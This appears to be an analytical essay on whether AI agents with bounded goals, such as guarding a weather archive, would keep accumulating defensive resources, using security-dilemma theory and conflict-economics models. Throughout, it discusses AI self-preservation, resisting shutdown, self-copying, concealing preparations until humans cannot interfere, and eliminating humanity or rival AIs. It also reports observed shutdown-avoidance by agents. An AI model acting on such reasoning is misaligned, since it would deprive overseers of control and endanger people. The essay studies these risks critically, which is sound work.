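# Defensive Resource Accumulation and Security Dilemmas Among AI Agents with Bounded Goals

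## Modest goals and the security dilemma

Defensive accumulation is the gathering of resources to protect something already achieved, rather than to achieve more. An AI with a small, harmless-looking goal might still accumulate a lot for this reason. Other agents, human or artificial, may be unable to tell its precautions from preparations for an attack, and may start arming themselves. Scholars of international relations have studied the same problem among states since 1950 and call it the security dilemma.

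Suppose a town council asks an AI agent to turn two centuries of local weather records into a digital archive and to keep that archive complete and unaltered. The agent finishes the archive in a week, and from then on it picks whichever actions it expects to preserve the files. Expanding the archive or adding other towns' weather would not serve this goal. The goal is bounded, meaning that a limited amount of resources, in this case a single cheap server, can fully achieve it. Keeping one statue upright or one valley free of buildings is also a bounded goal, but winning as many chess games as possible is not, because there is always another game.

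After completing the archive, the agent must also keep it complete, and it could fail to do so on any later day. If the chance of losing the archive in a given year is *q*, and the years are independent, the chance that it survives *T* years is (1 − *q*)^*T*. At a yearly risk of 1%, the archive has about a 37% chance of surviving a century. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1% raises that chance to 90%, and cutting it to 0.01% raises it to 99%. So an agent that has completely succeeded can still gain something by using more resources to protect the archive, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that this alone could lead an agent with a tiny goal to accumulate enormous resources.

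The agent would use energy, matter, computing power, money, and copies of itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an AI, unlike a single human, can replicate itself as far as the available computing power allows. The agent could also convert one resource into another, since money buys computing power, computing power runs copies, and copies can earn money or stand guard.

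An agent has an instrumental reason to want something when having it would help achieve the agent's goal, whether or not the agent values it otherwise. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all goals give an agent the same few instrumental reasons, including reasons to avoid destruction and acquire resources. He called the resulting tendencies drives, and expected any sufficiently advanced system to have them unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

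In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he gave the example of a chess robot, which can't play once someone switches it off and so will resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for who gets hurt. The weather archive is a harder case for his argument, since more resources cannot make a complete archive more complete. But the agent still has reason to protect the archive and itself, and more resources can help it do that. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the point about self-preservation with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot that can't fetch coffee if someone turns it off on the way. According to the same survey, ambitious goals are likely to produce more power-seeking than simple ones. That is probably right for most simple goals, but a goal with no end date is less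 simple than fetching coffee.

Not every capable agent has to behave this way, either. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), imagines an AI that plans strategically to direct electricity to a single town but doesn't consider plans that involve seeking power. He suggests that training might well produce such habits, since it will presumably select against any power-seeking that trainers can observe. Tests provide some evidence on the other side. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic and the research groups Palisade Research and Apollo Research have each seen agents try to avoid shutdown, and that in a handful of cases agents tried to copy themselves to another machine. Omohundro's argument doesn't require agents to want to survive in a human sense, and the paper adds that these results don't mean current systems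 do.

The weather archive can be in danger even if no one dislikes it, because other agents have uses for the disk space and electricity it uses. Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes agents with a motive to take what others hold, by means ranging from trade to murder. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that competing agents have an incentive to control resources that would be useful to their opponents. The archive agent needs only one server, but it might have reason to buy a thousand to keep them from anyone who could threaten the archive.

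### Herz, Butterfield and Jervis

When the agent buys those thousand servers, it creates a problem for any neighbour who is watching. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz argued that it arises wherever groups live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each group fears attack and gathers power to escape the power of the others, which makes the others less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst. Since no group can ever feel entirely safe, Herz wrote, "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on."

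A security dilemma arises when the steps one agent takes for its own safety make others less safe. This can lead to a spiral, a sequence of defensive build-ups in which each is a response to the last.

The British historian Herbert Butterfield arrived at nearly the same idea at the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a lecture published in 1950, he remarked that people at war see only the enemy's sins, while historians writing much later often find two half-rights, one perhaps too wilful and the other perhaps too proud. His book *History and Human Relations* followed in 1951. Booth and Wheeler (2008) explain in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* how he differed from Herz. Herz thought fear created a structure of conflict between groups, while Butterfield traced the fear to people's inability to grasp how their own peaceful motives could look threatening to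 others. Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen ever overcoming this inability, as *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008) recounts, but Herz thought adversaries could come to understand each other's fear. This disagreement has practical consequences for AIs because a rival might one day be able to read their programs.

The American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, developed the idea into something closer to a theory. He contrasted states with householders, who can put bars on their windows or move to a safer street without alarming anyone but burglars. Britain between the world wars wanted a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy able to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. An off-site backup of the weather archive is like the bars on the windows, while a large computing cluster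 that hunts for intruders across the network is more like the navy, because it could also be used to attack.

The security dilemma can arise without malice. Charles Glaser's 1997 paper *The Security Dilemma Revisited* credits Jervis's article mainly with explaining how states with compatible goals still end up competing and fighting. The dilemma does require the absence of an enforcer. Japan pushed into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War partly to secure supplies, and Jervis argued that an international authority able to guarantee access would have removed that motive. If a court could reliably protect the archive's server, the agent would have much less reason to arrange protection of its own.

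A security dilemma also requires uncertainty about aims, including future aims. A state that is content today may later have new leaders, and its current leaders cannot bind them. If a government becomes sure that its neighbour is hostile, it faces what Booth and Wheeler would call a strategic challenge rather than a security dilemma. The government may be wrong, in which case two states that both wanted to be left alone have become enemies.

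The last condition for a security dilemma is that precautions would also be useful in an attack. Defenses can look threatening when their owner also has offensive weapons, which is roughly how Russian and Chinese planners have seen American missile defense. Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on how well an observer can tell the two uses apart and on whether attack or defense is cheaper.

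A defensive perimeter can grow even without a rival nearby. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every five years or so he found a new sphere to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India. The archive's agent could expand in the same way, securing the server, then the building's power supply, then the substation, then the company that owns the substation. Each step protects the one before it, but that gives the people who depend on the substation no reason to feel reassured.

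### Security seekers and greedy agents

A security seeker wants only to keep what it has, while a greedy agent would take from others even if it were perfectly safe. The archive agent is a security seeker, but its neighbours have to consider that it might be greedy, and the right way to treat it depends heavily on which it is.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a Center on Long-Term Risk research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, defines greed and fear using a game in which two players each choose whether to hold back or arm. A player's payoff is *R* if both hold back, *P* if both arm, *T* if it alone arms, and *S* if it alone holds back. Greed is *T* − *R*, the gain from arming against a player who holds back. Fear is *P* − *S*, the loss avoided by arming against a player who also arms.

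In the Stag Hunt, the agent's payoffs are *R* = 3, *T* = 2, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0. Greed is −1 and fear is 1, roughly what one would expect of a security seeker. If the agent believes the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back earns it 3*p* on average and arming earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so it does better to hold back whenever *p* is above one half. If defeat is worse, with *S* at −9 instead of 0, fear rises to 10, and the agent needs to be more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure that the other will hold back, even though its own aims are just as peaceful. This fits Jervis's claim that the harm from being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly.

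By contrast, in the agenda's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma (*T* = 0, *R* = −1, *P* = −2, *S* = −3), greed and fear are both 1, so a player scores one point more by arming, whatever the other player does. Reassurance therefore doesn't help in a single round. The payoffs would have to change, for instance because the game repeats or because someone can punish a player who arms.

Real payoffs are harder to read than these. Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, a line to Seistan would give Britain a considerable defensive advantage if only Britain built one, and Russia a considerable *offensive* advantage if only Russia did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a lot of money for nothing, but this was still better than letting Russia build alone.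 Therefore Britain should build. The memorandum left out the case in which neither side builds, and without that payoff we can't tell whether Britain was greedy or merely afraid. It also counted the same kind of railway as defensive or offensive depending on whose it was.

A security seeker may prefer to be armed while others are not, simply because the others could change their minds later. The payoff table doesn't show this motive, so the preference looks like greed. An outside observer who sees only the agent's choices would find it very hard to distinguish this preference from actual greed.

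### Where AIs are unlike states

Most of this theory is about states, and AIs differ from states in ways that cut in both directions.

Jervis thought international life was less brutal than it might be partly because states, unlike individual people, are hard to kill. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait and see what its neighbour does. An AI with dormant backups in a dozen places could be even more patient, because it could lose a server, watch what happens, and restore itself. Jervis thought the safest kind of invulnerability was mostly passive, protecting its owner without being able to menace anyone else. Dormant backups come close to that, whereas a million running copies are a workforce and possibly an army. But backups provide this protection only if the thing the agent guards can also be copied. Copies of a weather archive are as good as the original, but an agent that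 guards a statue cannot protect it this way.

AIs may also be able to inspect one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects machine intelligence to change how well agents can model one another and verify parts of one another's internal workings. If Butterfield was right about where the fear comes from, this would address its source, because an agent could show a rival its aims instead of describing them. An agent could even change its aims in order to reveal the change. In his talk, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, with the example of an agent that adds a taste for retribution to its goals and then shows this to others so that they believe its threats. However, a rival might be able to read an agent's program without understanding it. The old worry about a state's future leaders also applies to an AI that can rewrite itself or build a successor, and because that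 change might take only hours, inspecting the current program would help much less.

Power could also shift quickly. A fleet takes years to build, and rivals can count the ships. The Center on Long-Term Risk leaves open whether AI capabilities will grow gradually or in jumps, but jumps would make it unsafe for a cautious party to wait, and they would also undermine bargains. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a deal between humans and a self-preserving AI would likely hold only until the AI became able to take over.

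Jervis argues that a state loses less in defeat when the winner shares its ideology or customs, which softens the security dilemma. Two AIs with unrelated goals may have nothing like this in common, and the winner might wipe the weather archive to free disk space. But a rival with no interest in weather records also has no hostility toward them, and it would give up almost nothing by sparing one server. The most hopeful thing about bounded goals seems to be that others give up little by respecting them, provided they can find out that the goals really are bounded.

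A less hopeful difference is that states arm less, as Jervis noted, when pressing concerns at home compete for the funds. The archive agent's one task is complete, so it has no other use for a server it spends on defense. Designers might build in a restraint. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions, among the exceptions to Omohundro's argument, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. An archive agent whose goal included some of this would at least have a reason to stop adding defenses.

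Does an agent guarding a finished achievement eventually stop seeking more defense because, by its own goals, the drawbacks of more protection outweigh the extra safety? If not, what could limit its demand for defense?

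## An AI guarding one small region

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom suggested that an AI guarding one small region might never stop accumulating resources. He imagined a superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at finding ways to reach its goals, that cares only about what happens on its home planet. He argued that it would still have reason to gather resources from the rest of the universe, partly to build "ever-more robust defenses" around the planet.

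The argument has five premises:

1. The agent is a singleton, a single decision-maker with no rival able to oppose it.
2. Its technology can turn ordinary matter and energy into almost anything it has a use for, including backup systems and perimeter defenses. Such projects could easily use up more than one planet.
3. More resources would make the home planet at least slightly safer, or would let the agent calculate slightly better ways of using what is already there.
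4. Collecting resources becomes very cheap. Once the agent can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from whatever material it finds, it pays for one successful launch and the copies do the rest.
5. The cost keeps falling, so the next load of resources can be worth collecting even when it adds very little.

Bostrom concluded that the agent might keep adding safeguards indefinitely. Its probes would spread in all directions at some fraction of the speed of light, stopping only when the expansion of the universe had carried the remaining galaxies out of reach.

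The argument depends heavily on the fifth premise. The benefit of acquiring another load of resources shrinks over time, and so does the downside. The agent continues only while the benefit is greater. If the downside levels off at some small amount while the benefit approaches zero, the agent should eventually stop. Bostrom wrote that the process "might well continue indefinitely", which seems about as strong a claim as the premises allow.

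The first premise is odd because a singleton has no rivals, so it isn't obvious what the defenses are for. They might protect the planet from asteroids, faults in the agent's own machines, or a rival that appears later. But the argument is then simplest when the agent has the least to defend against.

The expansion could also create dangers. In a footnote, Bostrom says that a singleton unsure of its stability might avoid inventions that would help rebels or make a breakup more destructive. Self-copying probes seem to be such an invention. If one line of probes developed a fault after a million years of copying, the AI's own probes might threaten the home planet it guards.

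Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence would probably kill everyone, give a shorter version of Bostrom's argument in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They use the human need for oxygen as an example of a preference that can be satisfied. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but someone with enough air doesn't keep stockpiling canisters. They think an AI with many complicated preferences would probably have at least one that can never be fully satisfied, and that a single such preference is enough to give it a use for the whole universe.

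They then consider an AI that only wants one particular car to be red. It could still spend energy making extra sure of the color and building defenses so that nobody could ever paint the car blue. They argue that an AI that wants to defend even one thing until the end of time will prefer to spend the universe's resources on defending it.

But the oxygen example also counts against them. People will need air tomorrow as well as today, but they don't hoard it, because they are very unlikely to run out and canisters take up space. Wanting something to last doesn't by itself create an endless demand for protection. The demand also depends on how likely a loss is, how much the next precaution would help, and what must be given up for it.

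### Humans, rival AIs and hypothetical enemies

Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would be a threat to a superintelligence mainly because they could build another one. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of the supplement, they argue that preventing that would be urgent, because the AI doesn't control when the next one arrives and might have to act before it was ready. They add that a group of superintelligences that had agreed to share the universe would have the same reason to keep newcomers out.

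Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI would have reason to worry about sharing the universe's resources with a newcomer and about being destroyed by it. Sharing would be no great loss to an agent with a bounded goal that needs only one server, but the risk of destruction applies to the weather archive as much as to anything else.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an AI would probably find it easier to take humanity apart than to protect all its infrastructure from whatever superintelligence humans built next. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans far below one in a billion by using far less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter pointed out that assigning several superintelligent police officers to every living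 person would take few resources compared with feeding those people.

By Christiano's figures, killing everyone would make an archive agent's archive safer by less than one part in a billion. A completely indifferent agent might still do it for that gain, but an agent that valued human survival at a billionth of what it valued the archive would do better to leave people alone. Christiano therefore thought the main question was whether an AI would care about humans even slightly. Soares replied that his post was only about AIs that don't care at all. He had written in that post that getting an AI to care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals.

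Christiano's figures are for very powerful AIs. He thought a weak AI might find it hard to stop humans from being a threat without killing them, and that an AI at war with an equal might seize humans' resources to gain a few days. Soares didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. So even on Christiano's more optimistic view, humans would be in most danger from a guardian that was still fairly weak or had a serious rival.

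Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger list more enemies in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*. The AI's owners are among them, since they might switch it off. The others are nation states, teams working on other AIs, any other AIs that already exist, and hypothetical enemies such as a future rival or an alien AI. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that these enemies give an AI a drive to militarize, which they define as building the means to kill opponents or change their will without negotiating, and adopting strategies for winning.

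They think other AI teams are probably a more urgent threat than states, because another AI could be much harder to fight. They estimate that if 1,000 teams were due to succeed at random times over a single year, the second AI would arrive about eight hours after the first. They concede that most existing teams were not trying to build general intelligence, but the estimate still shows why an AI might want to act against competitors that don't exist yet.

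Turchin and Denkenberger limit their claim to AIs that have unbounded goals or that aim at their own long-term existence. The archive agent could fall into the second group, since it expects to be the one guarding the archive next century. However, they write that an AI that doesn't aim to dominate the world would probably have little effect on events and could be neglected. That conclusion seems hasty, since such an AI could still alarm its neighbors by preparing for attacks that never come.

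Some of the enemies on the list are also avoidable. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI that works with its owners would have an advantage over one that rebels, because the rebel makes more enemies and loses its owners' help. An archive agent on good terms with the town council has one fewer threat to defend against. It can't rule out hypothetical enemies this way, because no inspection could show that a rival will not appear in ten thousand years. An agent that treated any remaining threat as sufficient reason for more defense would therefore always have a reason to add more.

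### Does the demand for security level off?

A remaining threat is a reason for more defense only if more defense would reduce it by enough. The numbers below are an illustration, not an estimate of any real risk. Suppose that the archive is worth 1 to its agent if it survives and 0 if it doesn't, and that with no defenses the chance of losing it is 10%. The agent can add *r* units of defense, and each unit costs *c*, measured on the same scale as the value of the archive. The agent wants the smallest possible total of

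risk(*r*) + *cr*,

so it adds defense until one more small step would reduce the risk by no more than the step costs.

Suppose first that the risk falls exponentially, as 0.1*e*^(−*r*), so that each unit removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The total is smallest when 0.1*e*^(−*r*) = *c*, which gives *r* = ln(0.1/*c*). At *c* = 0.001, the best stock is 4.6 units. If *c* falls by a factor of a thousand, to 0.000001, the best stock rises only to 11.5 units.

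If the risk instead falls as 0.1/(1 + *r*), the benefit of each added unit shrinks more slowly. The best stock is then √(0.1/*c*) − 1, which is 9 units at the higher cost and 315 at the lower one. The table also includes a curve that falls even more slowly and a cost low enough that it might apply to an agent with self-copying probes.

| How the risk falls | Best stock at *c* = 0.001 | Best stock at *c* = 0.000001 | Best stock at *c* = 0.000000000001 |
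|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*e*^(−*r*) | 4.6 | 11.5 | 25.3 |
| 0.1/(1 + *r*) | 9 | 315 | about 316,000 |
| 0.1/√(1 + *r*) | 12.6 | about 1,360 | about 13.6 million |

Bostrom is right that in all three cases the best stock grows without limit as the cost approaches zero. But on the exponential curve, cutting the cost of defense tenfold adds only 2.3 units, and the neighbors might never notice. On the slowest curve, the same cut more than quadruples a large stock. An agent that goes from 11 units to 25 and one that goes from 1,360 to 13.6 million are both increasing their safeguards "indefinitely", but only the second looks like it is starting to expand on a cosmic scale.

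Which curve applies depends on the threat. If each copy of the archive has an independent 10% chance of being lost, then four copies leave a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing them all, and every further copy cuts the risk by another factor of ten. So accidents tend to produce the exponential curve. An enemy hunting for every copy makes the losses correlated, so the risk falls more slowly. The risk may also fall slowly if each new defense covers a less likely danger than the last, as it would for an agent preparing for one hypothetical enemy after another.

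An agent has no reason to acquire more defenses against a risk that defense cannot reduce. Suppose that 2 percentage points of the original 10% risk come from something no defense can stop, and the other 8 fall exponentially as the stock grows. At *c* = 0.001 the best stock is then 4.4 units, slightly less than before, even though the archive will never be completely safe.

The archive agent has no other use for its money, so spending a million dollars on guards costs it something only if the spending makes the archive less safe in another way, perhaps by leaving nothing for repairs. Bostrom similarly argues that an agent that has made the 32 paperclips it was asked for will keep checking them until some other action looks better. An agent with a single finished goal may therefore have a very low *c* and could easily end up on the right-hand side of the table. A designer who wants the agent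 to stop has to give it some other reason to do so.

### End dates, discount rates and accepted risks

One option is to give the goal an end date. If the council asks the agent to keep the archive intact for ten years, the agent gains nothing from a defense that would be ready in the eleventh. This rules out almost everything in Bostrom's scenario, since interstellar probes would take far too long to be useful. But it doesn't rule out quickly seizing the data center next door, because the agent may still want a great deal of protection within the ten years.

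A discount rate, which makes the agent care less about events the further in the future they are, need not stop the expansion, as Bostrom explains in another footnote. Suppose the agent is considering whether to launch one more probe in 100 million years. Discounting shrinks the probe's benefit and cost by nearly the same factor, so if the launch will be worthwhile when the time comes, it is also worthwhile by today's reckoning.

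This works only if the benefit arrives soon after the resources are spent. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a benefit that arrives 1,000 years after the launch counts for about 1/21,000 of its full value, so it would have to be worth about 21,000 times the resources spent. Bostrom allows for this, saying that a high discount rate could discourage a singleton from investing in a technology at all. Discounting therefore discourages slow, resource-intensive projects more than quick ones that need few resources.

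The agent could also accept a fixed level of risk and stop adding defenses once the chance of losing the archive falls to, say, 1%. In the illustration, it would stop at 2.3 units on the exponential curve and at 9 units on the 0.1/(1 + *r*) curve. Unlike the best stocks in the table, these amounts would stay the same even if defense became a thousand times cheaper.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such an agent would stay as its designers made it. In *Can we just make it lazy?* they argue that satisficing AIs, which stop when a result is good enough, are not a stable equilibrium. An AI that accepts any way of getting the job done might find that the easiest way is to build a second AI that works much harder. It might also modify itself to stop satisficing, if that were easy.

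This shows that an accepted level of risk is not enough by itself, because the limit doesn't restrict *how* the agent reaches 1%. This doesn't mean the agent would usually choose the dangerous route. If it reached 1% with a few backups, it would not need a tireless assistant, and a goal that also counted the assistant's use of resources would give it a reason not to build one.

Yudkowsky and Soares's longer reply, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, is mostly about training. They expect companies to avoid lazy AIs because such AIs are less profitable. They also predict that even a large international effort to train one would produce only superficial laziness, which would fail as the AI became superintelligent, because planning to push as hard as possible toward an outcome is simpler than planning to push by just the right amount. They cite no particular experiment for this. The prediction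 may well be true, but it concerns how people will build AIs, and it leaves open whether an agent that really did accept a 1% risk would behave safely.

### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to a step that usually comes earlier in the argument. He separates three claims: that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals; that agents are likely to pursue those things; and that they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad argues that the best-known arguments give little support to the third claim, which the case for catastrophe depends on.

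Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue similarly that states can seek power without obliterating every competitor, since they may care at least modestly about people elsewhere. In the illustration, these other values would raise *c*. If the archive agent thinks taking over a hospital's servers is bad in itself, it has a reason to stop that is unrelated to the archive's safety.

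The bounded agents in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky and Soares's examples don't have these other values. Thorstad examined a model built on a similar assumption in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). The model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, divides the universe into regions. An agent has preferences about what happens in each region, and at every step it decides how to distribute its resources among them. Roughly, the agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and strictly prefers to if the resources would achieve more elsewhere. An agent that guards one planet and cares about no other region would therefore strip all the others whenever this made its planet even slightly safer.

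Thorstad says that a result of this kind depends mainly on how the agent weighs one thing against another, and little on the usefulness of power. He also thinks it is wrong to assume that a superintelligence would lack moral understanding or motivation, when existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments. He acknowledges that a system can reproduce a judgment without acting on it. But his objection does show that the guardian argument assumes an agent that cares about nothing except its bounded goal. An agent that also had ordinary scruples might not be dangerous in the same way.

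Other arguments try to avoid assumptions about what the agent wants by counting possible goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a simple model, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favor actions that keep more options open. In reply, Thorstad imagines Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward assignments favor going there. He concludes that counting reward assignments reveals little about what any particular agent will do.

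J. Dmitri Gallow also considers agents with randomly chosen desires. In *Instrumental Divergence* he finds that rationality biases them only in certain ways, including toward leaving less to chance and keeping their present desires. This weakens the claim that most agents will seek power. It is much less reassuring about the archive agent, whose desires are not random and whose whole job is to leave less to chance. Extra protection could serve its goal even if it would be useless for most others.

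These arguments don't establish how much protection the agent will seek. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that human control is a disadvantage to AIs whatever their goals, concedes in response to Gallow that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size isn't enough to make a prediction. Likewise, the archive agent may prefer more safety to less, but that preference alone doesn't determine whether it stops at 4.6 units or at 13.6 million.

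### When others respond

Extra resources are guaranteed to help only if nothing else changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states this as an inequality. If Π₁ is the set of plans open to an agent now, Π₂ is a larger set that includes all of them, and *V*(π) is the expected value of plan π, then

sup *V*(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup *V*(π) over Π₁,

where "sup" means roughly the best value the agent can reach. The agent can always ignore its new options and do what it would have done anyway. But the result assumes that the old plans are still available and still worth as much as before. Buying a thousand servers may break that assumption, because a neighbor who notices the purchase may now want to attack.

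The satiation example can include provocation if *c* stands for the risk it adds. Suppose that each unit of defense adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that a frightened neighbor destroys the archive. On the exponential curve the best stock is again 4.6 units, which lowers the total risk to about 0.6%. The total rises to 2% at 20 units and 10% at 100 units, the same as with no defenses. An agent that cared only about the archive would therefore stop at 4.6 units.

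One reply is that the agent could hide its preparations. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to avoid attracting attention until humans can no longer interfere with it, and after that it has no reason to worry about provoking them. Fear of provocation therefore restrains an agent only while others can see its preparations and act against them. This fits the conclusion of *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) that the usefulness of power predicts behavior better for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Bostrom's singleton already has that power, so the objection from provocation barely applies to it.

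Bostrom was more cautious about agents that do have rivals. He noted that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile, for instance because the others have already taken the accessible resources. He also wrote that if a superintelligence is unsure whether powerful rivals exist, strategic considerations complicate its reasons for acting "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend" and might importantly qualify his examples.

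A rival that arms in response can also prevent the demand for defense from leveling off, even with the exponential curve that kept a lone guardian's demand low. Suppose a rival holds *a* units it could use to attack, and the risk to the archive is 0.1*e*^(−(*r* − *a*)), up to a maximum of 1. At *c* = 0.001 the best stock is now *a* + 4.6, so the agent always wants 4.6 units more than the rival has. If the rival has 10, the agent wants 14.6. If the rival guards something of its own and reasons the same way, it then wants 19.2, and no pair of stocks satisfies both of them.

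The build-up has a limit, because neither side will put more into defense than its achievement is worth. But at *c* = 0.001 the limit is about 1,000 units, more than 200 times what the agent would want alone. At *c* = 0.000001 it is about a million, so lowering *c* makes the potential race much longer.

Turchin and Denkenberger consider whether a superintelligence would foresee such a race and hold back. They think this could work if there were only one AI, but with several, the build-up would result from how the AIs interact, and no single AI's wisdom could prevent it. Manhattan Project scientists predicted the dangers of a nuclear arms race in 1945, and the race happened anyway.

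## Two AIs dividing resources between use and defense

In the race just described, every unit of defense had a fixed cost *c*. In practice the cost depends on what else the same resources could have done, because a computer can't run a factory while it is watching for intruders. Economists have studied this choice between producing things and fighting over them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, trace the first model of it to Trygve Haavelmo in 1954, and credit much of the later work to Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman.

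In these models no court or police force protects anyone's property. Each party divides its resources, *R*, between production and fighting effort, *F*. A contest function, a formula that turns each side's spending on conflict into its chance of winning or its share of the prize, then settles who gets what. The most common one gives party 1

*p*₁ = *F*₁^*m* / (*F*₁^*m* + *F*₂^*m*)

and leaves the rest to party 2. Only the ratio of the two efforts matters, so 20 units against 10 has the same result as 2,000 against 1,000. The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of fighting, meaning how much a lead in effort is worth. A party that spends twice as much as its rival gets 59% of the prize when *m* is 0.5, 67% when it is 1, and 94% when it is 4.

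In one derivation that Garfinkel and Skaperdas report, a higher *m* means that luck has less influence on who wins. For two AIs, *m* might be high if the better program almost always broke into the worse one, and low if the outcome mostly depended on which AI happened to find a bug first. In 2007, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of nobody who had estimated a contest function from data, so any value of *m* for AIs is a guess.

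### Two greedy agents

Suppose two greedy agents have 100 units each, and everything they produce goes into a common pool that they then contest. As an illustration, let each unit put into production yield one unit of output. Agent 1 then expects to receive

*p*₁ × (200 − *F*₁ − *F*₂).

One more unit of fighting gives an agent a larger share of a smaller pool. When both spend the same amount *F*, the extra unit raises the agent's share by *m*/(4*F*), and the pool is 2(*R* − *F*). The extra unit also costs the agent half a unit, because half of the lost output would have gone to it. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

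*F* = *mR*/(1 + *m*).

At *m* = 1 each agent spends 50 units on fighting and ends up with 50. At *m* = 0.5 each spends 33 and ends up with 67. Each would have had 100 if neither had armed. *The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022), a worked version of one of Hirshleifer's models, points out that when both sides increase their fighting effort together, their shares may stay the same while the pool shrinks.

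The formula rules out an unarmed peace between greedy agents, because one unit of arms against zero takes everything. That is a strong assumption. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a contest function in which the *difference* between the two efforts matters:

*p*₁ = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*F*₂ − *F*₁))).

With *k* = 0.01, the first unit of arms raises an agent's share from 50% to about 50.25%. The agent gains half a unit from a pool of 200 but loses the same amount by producing less. At any lower *k*, neither greedy agent gains by arming. Stergios Skaperdas had already shown more generally, in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (1992), that two selfish parties can both stay unarmed when fighting is ineffective enough, even if they meet only once.

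So a lot depends on how much the first few units of attack can do. The ratio formula roughly fits a weather archive on one unprotected server, since a single small attack could take all of it. The difference formula fits better if the archive has copies in many places.

Hirshleifer (1991) observed in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, because it is rational for them to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. If one agent starts with 140 units and the other with 60, then at *m* = 1 both still spend 50 on fighting and end up with 50. The richer agent has spent 36% of its resources on fighting, and the poorer one 83%. The richer agent increases its share of the total only when fighting is decisive enough. In this example, that requires an *m* of nearly 4, at which point the poorer agent is putting everything into fighting.

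Being good at production can also be a disadvantage. Suppose both agents have 100 units of resources, but one produces four units of output from each unit and the other produces one. At *m* = 1, the more productive agent spends about 42 units on fighting and the less productive one about 83, so the less productive agent gets two-thirds of the output. Skaperdas's 1992 paper describes the same inverse relation between productivity and power. An AI that is good only at guarding its archive could therefore be a serious opponent, because it gives up very little by arming.

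### When anarchy lasts

Economists use "anarchy" to describe a situation in which rivals have no authority above them. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer argued that anarchy can last only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns (a low *m*) and each party's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. His examples included Prohibition-era gangs in Chicago and animals that defend territories.

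*The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) explains that the first condition fails in Hirshleifer's model when *m* is above one. To see why the threshold is one, suppose two parties repeatedly fight over everything they hold, and both always put the same fraction of their holdings into the fight. If one party holds *x* times as much as the other, after the next round it holds *x*^*m* times as much. At *m* = 0.5, a lead of 2 to 1 shrinks to 1.41 and then to 1.19. At *m* = 2, it grows to 4, then 16, then 256, and soon one party has almost everything.

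The second condition matters especially for an agent with something to protect. If an archive needs 20 units to keep running, an agent left with 19 has failed to protect it. The two greedy agents with a common pool each end up with 100/(1 + *m*), which is less than 20 when *m* is above 4. Fighting would then use up enough resources on its own to destroy whatever either agent was guarding.

Hausken got the opposite result for groups with a collective action problem, where each member would rather leave the fighting to the others. In such groups, fighting and production can coexist even when *m* is above one. Human armies have this problem, but a thousand copies of one AI might not if they really share a goal. Hirshleifer treated each side as a single actor, so his model, in which coexistence is less stable, may be the better guide to AIs.

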